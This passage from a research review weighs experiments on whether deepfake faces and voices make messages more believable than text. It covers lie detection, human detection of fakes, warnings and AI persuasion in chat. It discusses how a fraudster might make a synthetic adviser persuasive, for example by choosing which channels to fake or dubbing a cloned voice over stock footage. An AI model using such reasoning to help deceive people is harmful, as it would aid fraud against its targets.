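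In the first experiment, 333 people watched either the normal video or one with a semi-transparent copy laid over it. The overlay reduced ease from 86.7 to 57.2 (d = 1.06) and credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 (d = 0.38). Wegmann and colleagues had hoped the effect would not look deceptive, but 74% of those who saw it thought someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% of those who saw the original. The fall in credibility could therefore reflect suspicion as much as the effort of following the video.

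The second experiment included a one-second audio delay. Its 355 participants each saw one of four versions: normal, ghosted, with an echo on the voice, or with the sound late. The delayed version scored 5.81 for credibility, which was not significantly below the normal one, and the two did not differ significantly in ease either. The published p-values imply that the normal version scored about 6.13, which would put the delayed version about 0.3 standard deviations lower, much the same as in ten Brinke and Weisbuch's experiment. With around 90 people per group and a correction for six comparisons, an effect of that size would usually fail to reach significance. The result is compatible with no effect and with one twice that size, so it is not clearly a failure to replicate.

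Viewers of the delayed video also found its presenter less vivid and liked it less, but they learned as much about viruses as the other viewers.

The third experiment provides stronger evidence against the fluency account. Wegmann and colleagues used AI to replace the presenter's face, voice or both, and 365 people each watched one version. Ratings of ease did not differ significantly between the four versions, and a further analysis supported the conclusion that the fully synthetic video was about as easy to watch as the recording. Yet its credibility was significantly lower, at 5.64 compared with 6.18. If the two videos were equally easy to watch, ease cannot explain that drop. However, most people moved the ease slider towards one end or the other, so the ratings may have missed small differences.

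These four versions also form a two-by-two design that pairs a recorded or synthetic face with a recorded or synthetic voice. The figures below for the two mixed versions are estimates calculated from the published p-values.

| Credibility (1–7) | Recorded voice | Synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded face | 6.18 | about 5.76 |
| Synthetic face | about 5.86 | 5.64 |

The matched versions average 5.91 and the mixed ones about 5.81, so the agreement effect is about 0.1 points, plus or minus about 0.2. If viewers strongly preferred consistency, they would have found the fully synthetic video more credible than the half-synthetic ones, but the estimates do not show this.

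Suspicion fits the results better. Among those who saw the fully synthetic version, 54% thought the video had been altered, compared with 14% of those who saw the recording, and people who suspected alteration gave lower credibility ratings (r = −0.40). The credibility measure may account for some of this, because a viewer who notices a synthetic face could call the video less authentic without doubting what it said about measles. The team made its deepfakes in 2023 and animated the face at only 256 by 256 pixels, so they probably contained flaws that newer systems avoid.

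### Photographs that prove nothing

Researchers have studied a similar effect for much longer with still pictures. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the person at work. One group judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and another judged "This famous person is dead". For unfamiliar names, the photograph made students more likely to accept whichever claim they were given, although it was not evidence for either.

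In a further experiment, short verbal descriptions such as "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium" worked about as well as photographs, so the effect did not depend on a special trust in photographs. Newman and colleagues suggest that pictures and descriptions help people imagine a claim and come up with spurious reasons to believe it. A student in a later pilot study accepted that macadamia nuts are related to peaches because, in the photograph, "they kind of look like peaches".

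Comparing claims with and without photographs measures only a channel effect. To study fit, researchers need to compare pictures that suit the claim with pictures that don't. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, did this in eight experiments, in which the claim about macadamia nuts might come with a photograph of the nuts, a photograph of a rubbish bin, or no photograph. The results depended on what else each person saw:

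| What each person saw | Effect of a fitting photo | Effect of an unrelated photo |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with fitting, unrelated and no photos | More belief | None |
| Claims with one kind of photo, and claims without | More belief | Mostly less belief |
| Claims of one kind only | None | None |

In the first row, the suitable photograph helped and the unsuitable one did no harm. In the second, the suitable photograph helped and the unsuitable one did harm. Both effects were small, and both disappeared in two experiments, with 301 people each, in which every participant saw only one kind of item. Low statistical power does not explain this well, because the pooled confidence interval for suitable photographs in those two experiments lies entirely below the interval from the second row.

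Replications have mostly found the basic photograph effect, but it is modest. In *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, King-Nyberg (2025) reviewed selected studies and estimated a typical effect of about d = 0.20, but warned that publication bias may have inflated it. The thesis also reports six preregistered experiments. The first three produced a pooled effect of 0.24, the fourth and sixth produced slightly larger effects, and the fifth found no significant effect. In the fourth, people judged 66% of claims true with a photograph and 63% without.

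*The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reported an effect of photographs that lasted two days. *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words* (Pulm, Gast and Rummel, 2024) found no effect, either immediately or 48 hours later. A conference abstract by Pulm and Rummel, which appears to describe the same failed replication, reports a sample of 96, which gives only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20.

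Some related research on mental ease looks even weaker. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) examined the claim that people base judgments on how easily examples come to mind, and concluded that publication bias could fully explain 200 significant results. This conclusion does not concern truth judgments, but it is a reason to prefer preregistered studies in this field.

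Repetition, which also makes claims easier to process, has a far larger effect than photographs. In King-Nyberg's fourth experiment, people who had read the claims earlier in the session judged 73% of them true, while people reading them for the first time judged 56% true. Repetition may also make pictures more believable. *Why We Fall for Fake Photos* (Benson, 2025) describes an international study in which people were more likely to think an image authentic if they had seen it before, even when AI had generated it.

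A picture can also persuade by looking like evidence, which has little to do with how easy the message is to follow. In the preregistered experiment reported in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025), people believed false headlines more when the accompanying AI-generated image was realistic and appeared to strongly support the headline. A forged screenshot of the takeover announcement would work this way, while a portrait of the adviser would at most make the claim easier to imagine.

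### Easier than what?

Newman and colleagues explain the missing effect by arguing that people notice a claim is easy to process only when it is easier than they expected, and someone who sees a photograph with every claim comes to expect that ease. But viewers can notice that a soundtrack is delayed without a second video for comparison, because they have spent their lives seeing lips move in time with voices.

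If this explanation also holds for speech, it supports a penalty for mismatch rather than a preference for consistency. Viewers expect ordinary agreement, so it shouldn't seem surprisingly easy to follow, whereas a lag should seem surprisingly difficult. Ten Brinke and Weisbuch showed participants normal and delayed videos in turn, which may have made the difference more noticeable. Wegmann and colleagues showed each participant only one video and found a similar estimate, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on seeing both, but their estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

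These effects may also depend on how much thought people give to a message. Participants in ten Brinke and Weisbuch's study judged 24 speakers in quick succession, which the researchers think encouraged them to go by feel. The researchers suggest that when people are able and motivated to think harder, ease could still influence their thoughts or make them more confident in their conclusions. Photographs also mainly affected claims whose truth people did not know. Almost no one would know whether a tip about an obscure company was true, but a person deciding whether to invest their savings has more reason to think carefully than a student rating a claim about macadamia nuts.

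## Mismatches as signs of lying or fabrication

A mismatch between a speaker's face and voice could mean that a real person is lying or that someone has fabricated the recording. Either can happen without the other. For example, a deepfake can contain a true statement. If lying makes people's faces and voices match less well, an AI-generated adviser has an advantage over a human fraudster, because software doesn't get nervous. If mismatches mainly reveal fabrication, the AI-generated adviser starts at a disadvantage, which shrinks as the technology improves.

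### Liars who look one way and sound another

Heinrich and Borkenau (1998), in *Deception and Deception Detection*, found that the impressions speakers give by sight and by sound match less well when they lie. The researchers videotaped people lying or telling the truth, then made a silent film and an audiotape from the recordings. Independent observers described the speakers' personalities from one or the other, and the researchers measured the mismatch as the difference between the two descriptions.

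Lying led to discrepancies in how agreeable (roughly, how kind and cooperative) speakers seemed. For example, a liar might look friendlier than they sounded. Observers tended to judge speakers with larger discrepancies dishonest. They detected lies well when they could hear the speaker and when the lie concerned the speaker's CV, and the discrepancies partly explained this success.

A mismatch that shows up in the average ratings of many observers may still be too small for one viewer to notice. Suppose a lying adviser looks one point more agreeable than he sounds, and a viewer's impressions of his face and voice each have a typical error of 1.5 points. The difference between the two impressions has a typical error of about 2.1 points (the square root of 1.5² + 1.5²), roughly twice the mismatch.

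Later work gives little support to the idea that liars are inconsistent. In ten Brinke and Weisbuch's videos, false descriptions were not significantly less consistent than true ones. But viewers in that study rated consistency directly, and the lies were about liking someone, not about careers, so the null result does not refute the narrower finding about agreeableness.

If conflicts between face and voice helped people catch liars, those who could both see and hear a speaker should do better than those with only one channel. Two research teams have made this comparison, using quite different lies. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) recorded 14 people who each told one true and one invented story about a bad experience, such as an accident or a crime. They gave 246 participants eight of the stories as transcripts, audio or video. In *Video killed the radio star?*, Evanoff,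 Porter and Black (2014) used 20 televised pleas for the return of a missing relative, half of them made by people who had killed that relative. Each of their 231 students judged all 20 pleas in a single format.

| Format | Accuracy, stories (Bogaard and colleagues) | Accuracy, pleas (Evanoff and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.1% | 54.1% |
| Audio | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| Silent video | not tested | 52.0% |
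| Video with sound | 47.4% | 51.2% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats in either study. Only the people who saw video with sound could notice a conflict between face and voice, and they had the lowest scores in both studies. Bogaard and colleagues cite several other experiments in which people judged lies better from audio alone than from video with sound, and some that found no difference.

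Adding a voice made lies less believable to Evanoff's students. Those who read transcripts believed 55% of the killers' pleas, while those who listened believed 47%. Readers also believed more of the honest pleas, so they were more trusting but no better at telling honest pleas from false ones. Bogaard and colleagues found no such difference, and their participants rated false stories about as credible as true ones in every format.

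Human liars already escape detection about half the time, even when viewers can see and hear them. Removing the mismatches between words, voice and face that lying might cause in a human speaker would therefore do little to help AI deceive people.

### An avatar with a human voice

Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, tested what happens when software hides a speaker's face. They used recordings of people describing someone they knew, truthfully or falsely. Each recording had three versions: the original, one with smoothed skin and a virtual background, and one that replaced the speaker with an animated avatar that resembled them but kept their voice. The two experiments had 2,000 participants in total, and each watched six videos, all of the same type in the first experiment and two of each type in the second.

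| | Original | Retouched | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–1), one type of video | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Trust (0–1), mixed types | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Judged truthful, one type | 59.9% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| Judged truthful, mixed types | 59.7% | 57.6% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy, one type | 52.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| Accuracy, mixed types | 54.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |

Avatars reduced trust in both experiments, and the reduction was much larger in the one that also showed participants ordinary faces. Participants' confidence in their own judgments fell only in that experiment, from 0.57 for the originals to 0.53 for the avatars. Yet people believed the avatars about as often as the originals and were no better or worse at catching lies. The study could detect changes in accuracy of three to five percentage points, so a smaller effect is possible.

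Participants reported using different cues for the avatars than for the original videos. With the original videos, 42% cited gaze and eye contact as an influence and 20% cited tone or pitch of voice. With the avatars, 17% cited gaze and eye contact and 42% cited voice. Their accuracy did not change, which suggests that the facial signals people normally rely on are of little use for detecting lies.

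Participants also trusted avatars less but were no more likely to call their statements lies. One wrote, "I immediately don't trust people who use avatars." A client might therefore distrust a fraudster with an obviously artificial face but still believe what the fraudster says. But the statements in the study were harmless stories about acquaintances, and people may be less forgiving when someone asks for their money.

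An avatar with a human voice is a mismatch in realism, but this experiment can't show that the mismatch reduced trust. It had no avatars with synthetic voices, so participants may have disliked avatars regardless of voice. The two experiments described earlier did include all four pairings of face and voice. Gong and Nass found that matching increased trust, while Wegmann and colleagues found no clear benefit.

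The age of the technology might explain this. Gong and Nass used a plainly artificial face in 2007, whereas many of Wegmann's viewers did not suspect their video had been altered. Perhaps mismatched realism causes distrust mainly when one half is obviously artificial. That would fit the evidence that uneven realism makes characters eerie. It would also mean that mismatches are a bigger problem for cartoonish avatars than for good deepfakes, but no one has tested this with current systems in an experiment that measures both unease and trust.

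### Fabricated presidential speeches

The flaws in a fabricated recording come from the production process, unlike those in a genuine recording of someone lying, so more channels give viewers more places to find them. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) demonstrated this in five preregistered experiments with 2,215 people. The main material was 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half real and half fabricated. The first experiment used deepfakes in which actors imitated the presidents' voices, and the third used synthetic voices and better video.

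| Format | Accuracy, actors' voices | Accuracy, synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

When the fakes used actors' voices, people were 24 percentage points more accurate when they heard a speech than when they read it. With synthetic voices, the gain was only 7 points. These figures come from two experiments that also differed in other ways. Only participants in the first were told that half the speeches were fake and given the answer after each one. The second experiment provides a fairer comparison because the same people judged both kinds of deepfake. They recognised 83% of those with actors' voices and 72% of those with synthetic voices.

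Adding video to a synthetic voice still improved accuracy by nine points. The lip movements in the deepfakes were altered, so viewers could check the mouth and its timing for flaws as well as the voice.

All these participants knew they were looking for fakes. In the fifth experiment, however, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each item. Deepfake videos again drew the most suspicion, but only about 32% of responses to them expressed any, compared with 13% for fake audio and 7% for fake transcripts.

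The fourth experiment shows how a well-matched face can make a fake more convincing. Groh and colleagues used genuine footage of the presidents, either with the original voice or with an actor's voice speaking the same words. The 206 participants judged whose voice it was, with or without the footage.

| Voice | Accepted as genuine, audio alone | Accepted as genuine, with real footage |
|---|---|---|
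| President | 76% | 84% |
| Actor | 15% | 25% |

The footage raised acceptance of both voices by about nine points each, even though the actor's voice did not belong to the face. Overall accuracy stayed at 80%. Groh and colleagues attribute the increase to how well the voice matched the footage. But they compared audio alone with audio plus well-matched footage, so they measured the effect of adding footage. To isolate the effect of agreement, they would also have needed footage that matched the voice badly.

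### Newer voices and videos

Synthetic voices have improved since then. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) analysed an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether recordings were real or fake, and compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021. In 2021, listeners judged 73% of real recordings and 27% of fakes to be real. In the new game, the figures were 64% of real recordings and 29% of fakes, so the gap narrowed from about 46 points to 35.

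Most of that change came from greater distrust of real voices, though some of the recordings came from newer collections, which may have been harder to judge. Listeners accepted about 39% of the output from commercial voice generators as real, a higher rate than for the average fake. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about four times in five, and recognised only about three in five AI-generated voices as artificial.

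People now do little better than guess when telling some kinds of AI-generated video from real video. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people equal numbers of real and AI-generated clips. Participants judged 64% of the real clips to be real, but also 57% of the clips that AI had generated from a text description. They did much better with clips that AI had made by animating a still image, correctly identifying 79%.

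In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues tested 973 people in November 2025 on everyday scenes, some made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Accuracy was 62.5%. The researchers had removed the sound from every video, so the result doesn't show whether people notice when a voice doesn't match the picture.

People do somewhat better when a familiar person is speaking. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 young adults watched videos of public figures and correctly identified 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the real videos. In most trials they reported using what they saw, what they heard and what they already knew. Using more of these sources was not associated with better detection of deepfakes, although it seemed to help them recognise real videos. Few participants relied on only one source, so the comparison is weak.

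The best recent evidence on agreement comes from *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), which tested 80 people with different levels of hearing. The study paired real and fake faces with real and fake voices in all four combinations, using open-source generators from early 2025, and discarded clips with obvious flaws. The table shows the share of fakes recognised by the 31 hearing participants and the 17 deaf participants who did not use cochlear implants.

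| What was fake | Hearing | Deaf |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 90.3% | 41.2% |
| Face only | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Face and voice | 87.1% | 85.0% |

Hearing participants also accepted 88.8% of the real clips, so they were not just calling everything fake. They did far better than people in most other studies, perhaps because they took the test in person, could replay the clips, and had to explain each decision.

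Clips with a fake face and a fake voice were not noticeably harder for hearing participants to recognise as fake than clips in which only one was fake. This suggests that these participants mostly noticed flaws within the face or the voice, because the fully fake clips should have been harder to recognise if mismatched realism were the main sign.

But fakes in both channels were also no easier to recognise, which is surprising if each channel is a separate check. Hearing participants missed 9.7% of fake voices and 14.5% of fake faces. If these misses were independent, participants should have missed only about 1.4% of fakes in both channels (0.097 × 0.145), but they missed 12.9%.

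Agreement could explain this shortfall, since a fake voice may stand out less beside a fake face than beside a real one. The misses may also have coincided for simpler reasons, such as some viewers paying less attention than others. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it included only 62 hearing judgments of clips in which the voice alone was fake.

Live conversation currently gives people many more clues. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people on video calls with AI agents without telling them they would be talking to AI. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never had. These figures may be too high because participants answered after the call, and asking how long they took to realise revealed that they had been talking to AI. The study also had no comparison group talking to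 real people.

The most common clues on these calls were unnatural movement (18% of responses) and the tone or pattern of the voice (16%). About 10% mentioned problems with lip-sync, the clearest mismatch between channels, and 7% mentioned timing and delays. The agents took an average of 3.8 seconds to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second in ordinary English conversation, so even perfectly matched lips and voice would not have made them seem human.

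Extra channels can still help people detect fakes, as the deaf participants' difficulty with fake voices shows. But that help probably shrinks as generators improve. It shrank when Groh and colleagues replaced actors with synthetic voices. None of these newer studies presented the same fake as a transcript, a recording and a video, so they don't show how much of the original advantage remains.

### A means of deception and a check on it

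Adding a channel has two opposing effects. It gives the fraudster another way to make the adviser appealing, and it gives the target another chance to notice that he is fake. If a share *d* of viewers notice, the share who believe the message is

belief = (1 − d) × belief if unnoticed + d × belief if noticed.

Suppose 40% of people would believe the investment tip if it came as a text message. If it came as a video, 50% of those who noticed nothing wrong would believe it, but only 10% of those who realised that the adviser was fake would. These invented figures give the following results.

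| Viewers who notice the fake | Viewers who believe the video | Change from text |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26% | −14 points |
| 25% | 40% | 0 |
| 5% | 48% | +8 points |
| 0% | 50% | +10 points |

The video backfires if more than a quarter of viewers notice. In this model, better generation reduces the number who notice but doesn't make the adviser more appealing. It can turn a video that works worse than text into one that works better, but the gain stops at 50%, which is what a genuine recording of an equally appealing adviser would achieve. A larger gain would require a more appealing adviser, or a stronger preference for consistency than the evidence so far supports.

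Real viewers, however, can recognise an artificial face and still believe the message, as the avatar experiments suggest. Widespread deepfakes may also make people warier of every recording. If the growing distrust of real voices in Müller and Choong's game reflects a general change, better AI generation could eventually make voices and faces less persuasive too, including those of honest advisers.

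Practice only partly restores people's ability to detect fakes. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged two sets of videos, learned the correct answer after each one, and then judged the same videos again. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one set and from 60% to 68% on the other. Because they had already seen the answers, the gain on unfamiliar deepfakes would probably be smaller. For voices, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not make them better at telling fake speech from real.

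A deceiver can also avoid the check by choosing which channels to fake. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes how someone could put a newsreader's cloned voice over stock footage. Viewers would see a plausible news report with no moving lips to compare with the voice. With pictures of a stock exchange, for example, the fraudster would need only a convincing voice.

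Whether a fraudster needs a fake voice to fit the face depends on the target. Pasternak's deaf participants accepted 59% of the clips in which only the voice was fake and 67% of the real ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The fake voice did not need to fit the face for them because they could hear little or nothing.

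## The same recorded message as text, audio and video

To find out which format changes more minds, researchers present one recorded message in several formats, keep the wording the same, and compare what people think afterwards. Experiments on detection can't answer this question.

### Seeing is believing

According to the "seeing is believing" account, people treat a video as a direct record of an event, which is reasonable as long as video is hard to fake. A transcript is somebody's report of what a speaker said, so the reader has to trust whoever typed it. Groh and colleagues describe a related idea, the realism heuristic, which predicts that people trust video and sound more than text because video and sound resemble the real world more closely.

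Someone can be certain that a politician called for free college tuition and still oppose the idea. How much a deceiver gains by convincing people that a speaker said something depends on the message. If a fraudster's video shows an invented adviser recommending a company's shares, it hardly helps the fraudster that the target is sure the adviser said it. But if the video shows the company's chief executive announcing a takeover, believing that she said it is almost the same as believing that the takeover will happen.

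### Seventy-two genuine clips

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, measured both kinds of belief. Their first study, with 4,266 Americans, used 48 professionally made political adverts on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage. The second, with 3,343, used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch the clip, read a transcript or receive nothing. The transcript contained every spoken word and described the important images, so both formats conveyed nearly the same information.

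Participants who had seen or read a message rated from 1 to 5 whether the event in it had happened, for example whether Bernie Sanders had said that public college should be free. All participants, including those who had received no message, also rated how much they agreed with the claim itself. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Political adverts | COVID-19 clips |
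|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened: video over text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the claim: video over text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share: video over text | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Agreement with the claim: text over no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average viewer was more confident than about 60% of readers that the event had happened, but agreed with the claim more strongly than only about 53% or 54% of them. The researchers could rule out an effect on agreement larger than 0.16 standard deviations. The largest effect on agreement for any individual clip was smaller than the smallest effect on belief. However, the statistical model pulled the estimates for individual clips towards the average, which makes the two sets of effects look a little more separate than they should.

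Video's advantage in persuasion is small partly because a single political message of any kind has little effect. Reading an advert's transcript moved agreement by 0.07, and watching the advert moved it by about 0.15, roughly twice as much. Wittenberg and colleagues think they may have overestimated the advantage, because a transcript is dull and a well-written article might persuade more people than a transcript would.

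Outside an experiment, however, video may attract more attention. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of people who come across a text stop to read it, and 20% stop for the video. Based on the figures for the adverts, the average effect on everyone who comes across the message would be 0.007 standard deviations for the text and 0.03 for the video, about four times as much. A format with a modest advantage per viewer could therefore matter more in a social media feed.

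All 72 clips were genuine, so people who believed them more were also right more often. The result may not apply to deepfakes, because video also gives viewers more chances to notice a fabrication.

### Political deepfakes against text

Many deepfake experiments have no text version for comparison. In one from the University of Amsterdam (2020), 287 people watched a short, imperfect deepfake of a Dutch politician saying something controversial, and most found it credible. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which such videos made people think less of the politicians they depicted. But people might have thought just as badly of the politicians after reading the same remarks.

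A later Dutch experiment with 1,244 people, *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* (2022), did include text. According to Groh and colleagues, participants found the deepfake no more persuasive or credible than the text alone.

Ching and colleagues found 22 relevant studies published by April 2024, of which only six compared deepfakes with text. Two found that deepfakes were no more credible than text, and two found that people rated deepfakes as more credible and more vivid. In one of the studies that favored deepfakes, the deepfake accompanied the text instead of replacing it, so its viewers also had more material. The other two studies measured false memories, in which people report remembering things that never happened. One presented invented events as text, as text with a photograph, or as a deepfake. The other used clips that put different famous actors into existing films, and asked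 people whether they remembered seeing these nonexistent versions. Deepfakes created false memories in both studies, but simple text created them about as well.

Earlier researchers who got similar results with doctored photographs suggested that this happens because a written story makes people process the false information more deeply. A reader has to imagine the scene, and may later confuse what they imagined with something they saw.

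These studies tested an older generation of technology. Their deepfakes came from YouTube, an art installation, face-swapping software and a mobile app, among other sources, and varied widely in lip-sync and sound quality. Only four of the 20 experimental studies in the review checked how convincing their deepfakes were. In the others, a null result may only reflect visible flaws in the deepfakes. Many experiments also used only a few videos, which Groh and colleagues suggest is one reason the findings conflict.

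A more recent paper, *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), reached much the same conclusion. It tested homemade deepfakes about fabricated political scandals on 443 people and compared them with text and synthetic audio. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases reduced the reported intention to vote for a politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text. Homemade videos are a fair test of what an amateur can do, but professionals with the best tools of late 2026 could make more convincing ones.

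Credibility ratings may also miss part of the harm. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler) criticises researchers for relying on these ratings and overlooking false beliefs and changed attitudes. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even when viewers suspected the footage was fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

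### Warning viewers in advance

If video persuades only because people believe it recorded a real event, telling them it is fake should remove its influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three preregistered experiments. In the first two, participants watched a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, admit to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific one that this video was a deepfake. Some people also read the warnings before watching a real recording of an actor.

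The table shows how many people in the second and third experiments thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Warning | Bribe, deepfake | Bribe, real recording | Eating meat, deepfake | Eating meat, real recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| General | 62.5% | 82.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 78.9% |

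In a comparison group that watched the bribery video with noise covering the confession, the figure was 10.4%. On a scale from −3 to 3, that group rated the official's guilt at −0.29 on average. The average was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those who read the specific warning, so the warning removed a little under two-thirds of the deepfake's influence. About half of the participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to find the person guilty.

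The general warning lowered the average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73, but those who read it were no more likely to think the video was a deepfake. Perhaps the warning made people less willing to rely on any video. Wittenberg's participants, by contrast, had become surer that an event took place, but their opinions changed little.

The whole case was fictional, which is one reason for caution. Participants knew nothing about the official except what the researchers told them, and some may have treated his confession as part of the story even after learning that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people in each.

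Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found similar results in two much larger experiments, with 1,250 people in each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated woman say she had recognised the driver as a local politician. A specific warning made viewers less likely to think the politician guilty, but they still thought him guiltier than did people who hadn't seen the video. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. This description affected judgments of guilt somewhat more than the warning did. Together, the warning and the unflattering description removed only about half of the video's influence.

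Neither team gave anyone the accusation or confession in writing, and their comparison groups never learned of it, so the experiments measure the combined effect of the false claim and the video. People often keep relying on written misinformation after a clear correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. If the politician wasn't driving, nobody knows who was, and the false answer remains the only one available. Correcting a letter from the supposed witness would leave the same gap, so the limited success of warnings is not evidence that video's influence is harder to correct than text's.

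Both teams asked for judgments right after the video, when the warning was still fresh. Ching and colleagues point out that people may later remember a message but forget the reason to disregard it, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. None of the 22 studies in their review measured outcomes after a delay.

### Recommendations that people hear

In *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, Stanford researchers Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019) found a more consistent advantage for sound over text. They had 396 people choose among three products after hearing or reading a recommendation for one of them. People followed spoken recommendations more often, whether the voice was human or automated. In another experiment, with 724 people, spoken recommendations beat handwritten ones even though participants thought the handwritten ones came from a more human source.

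In a third experiment, the choice had a small consequence because the 778 participants had to play whichever of two word games they chose. The regression coefficient for hearing the recommendation was 0.382. If this is the difference in log-odds between speech and text, about 59% of listeners would follow advice that 50% of readers followed. Reese (2023), in *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen*, reports that the researchers considered the effect small but consistent.

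Their explanation is that speech disappears as people hear it, which creates an urge to act before the information is gone. To test this, they showed a written recommendation in which each word vanished shortly after it appeared. People followed it as often as they followed the spoken version. If urgency is the cause, the effect here doesn't depend on the voice sounding warm, honest or human, or on it matching a text or face.

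*Not-so Easy Listening*, which covers fifteen experiments on shopping by voice, offers another explanation. Listeners found it harder than readers did to remember and compare several options, so they chose the recommended item more often, but they also put off choosing more often. An urge to act quickly would not explain the delays. The result also complicates the fluency account, because the spoken information was harder to process yet made people more likely to follow the recommendation. Munz acknowledges in *When voice guides our choice* that a human voice can also convey warmth and urgency that text lacks, so the effect may have more than one cause.

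The Stanford results don't contradict the political ones, because the tasks were different. Few people have firm views about which of two word games to play, whereas many of Wittenberg's participants already had opinions on healthcare or the minimum wage. The Stanford participants also had to decide immediately. Rating agreement with a policy involves no such action, so an urge to act would have little effect on the rating. The Stanford recommendations were short and simple, and Mariadassou's team did not find out whether they would still influence people after a delay or if the message were more complicated.

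In another of their experiments, 592 people either heard or read headlines about bad events in various places. Those who heard the headlines found the places less appealing as travel destinations than readers did, but did not believe the headlines significantly more. In Wittenberg's studies, by contrast, video affected belief much more than attitudes.

A voice message urging someone to buy shares before Friday is more like the Stanford recommendations than a political advert, because the listener probably has no opinion of the company and has to decide soon. But choosing a word game costs nothing, and people may be slower to act on a voice when their savings are at stake. Text also compares better with voice when the AI can reply to the reader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI could beat skilled human persuaders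 in live, text-only conversation.

### Formats that already fit together

All these comparisons between formats estimate a channel effect. Wittenberg's clips showed real people speaking in their own voices, so the channels agreed as well as they do in ordinary life. Makers of deepfakes also try to match voice and lips. Spearing and colleagues cast a mixed-race actress so that either a British or an Indian accent would be plausible, and chose synthetic voices to suit her age and appearance. None of these experiments included a version of the same video with a poorly matched voice and face.

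Wittenberg's figures allow a rough limit on how much the match between voice and face could have contributed. Video raised agreement with the adverts by 0.08 standard deviations more than text did. If a badly matched video would have been at least as persuasive as the transcript, a good match can account for no more than that 0.08. But a badly matched video could also be less persuasive than text. If it produced 0.10 less agreement than text, for example, a good match would add 0.18, of which 0.10 would only offset the effect of the mismatch.

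## AI persuaders that speak and show a face

Unlike a recording, a conversational AI can answer questions and respond to objections. Most research on how well such systems persuade has used typed chat, with no voice or face. To show that a voice and face add anything, a talking AI would have to persuade people more than text does, and text is already very effective.

### Typed persuasion and the number of claims

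In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK chat with one of 19 language models about political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model. The advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5.

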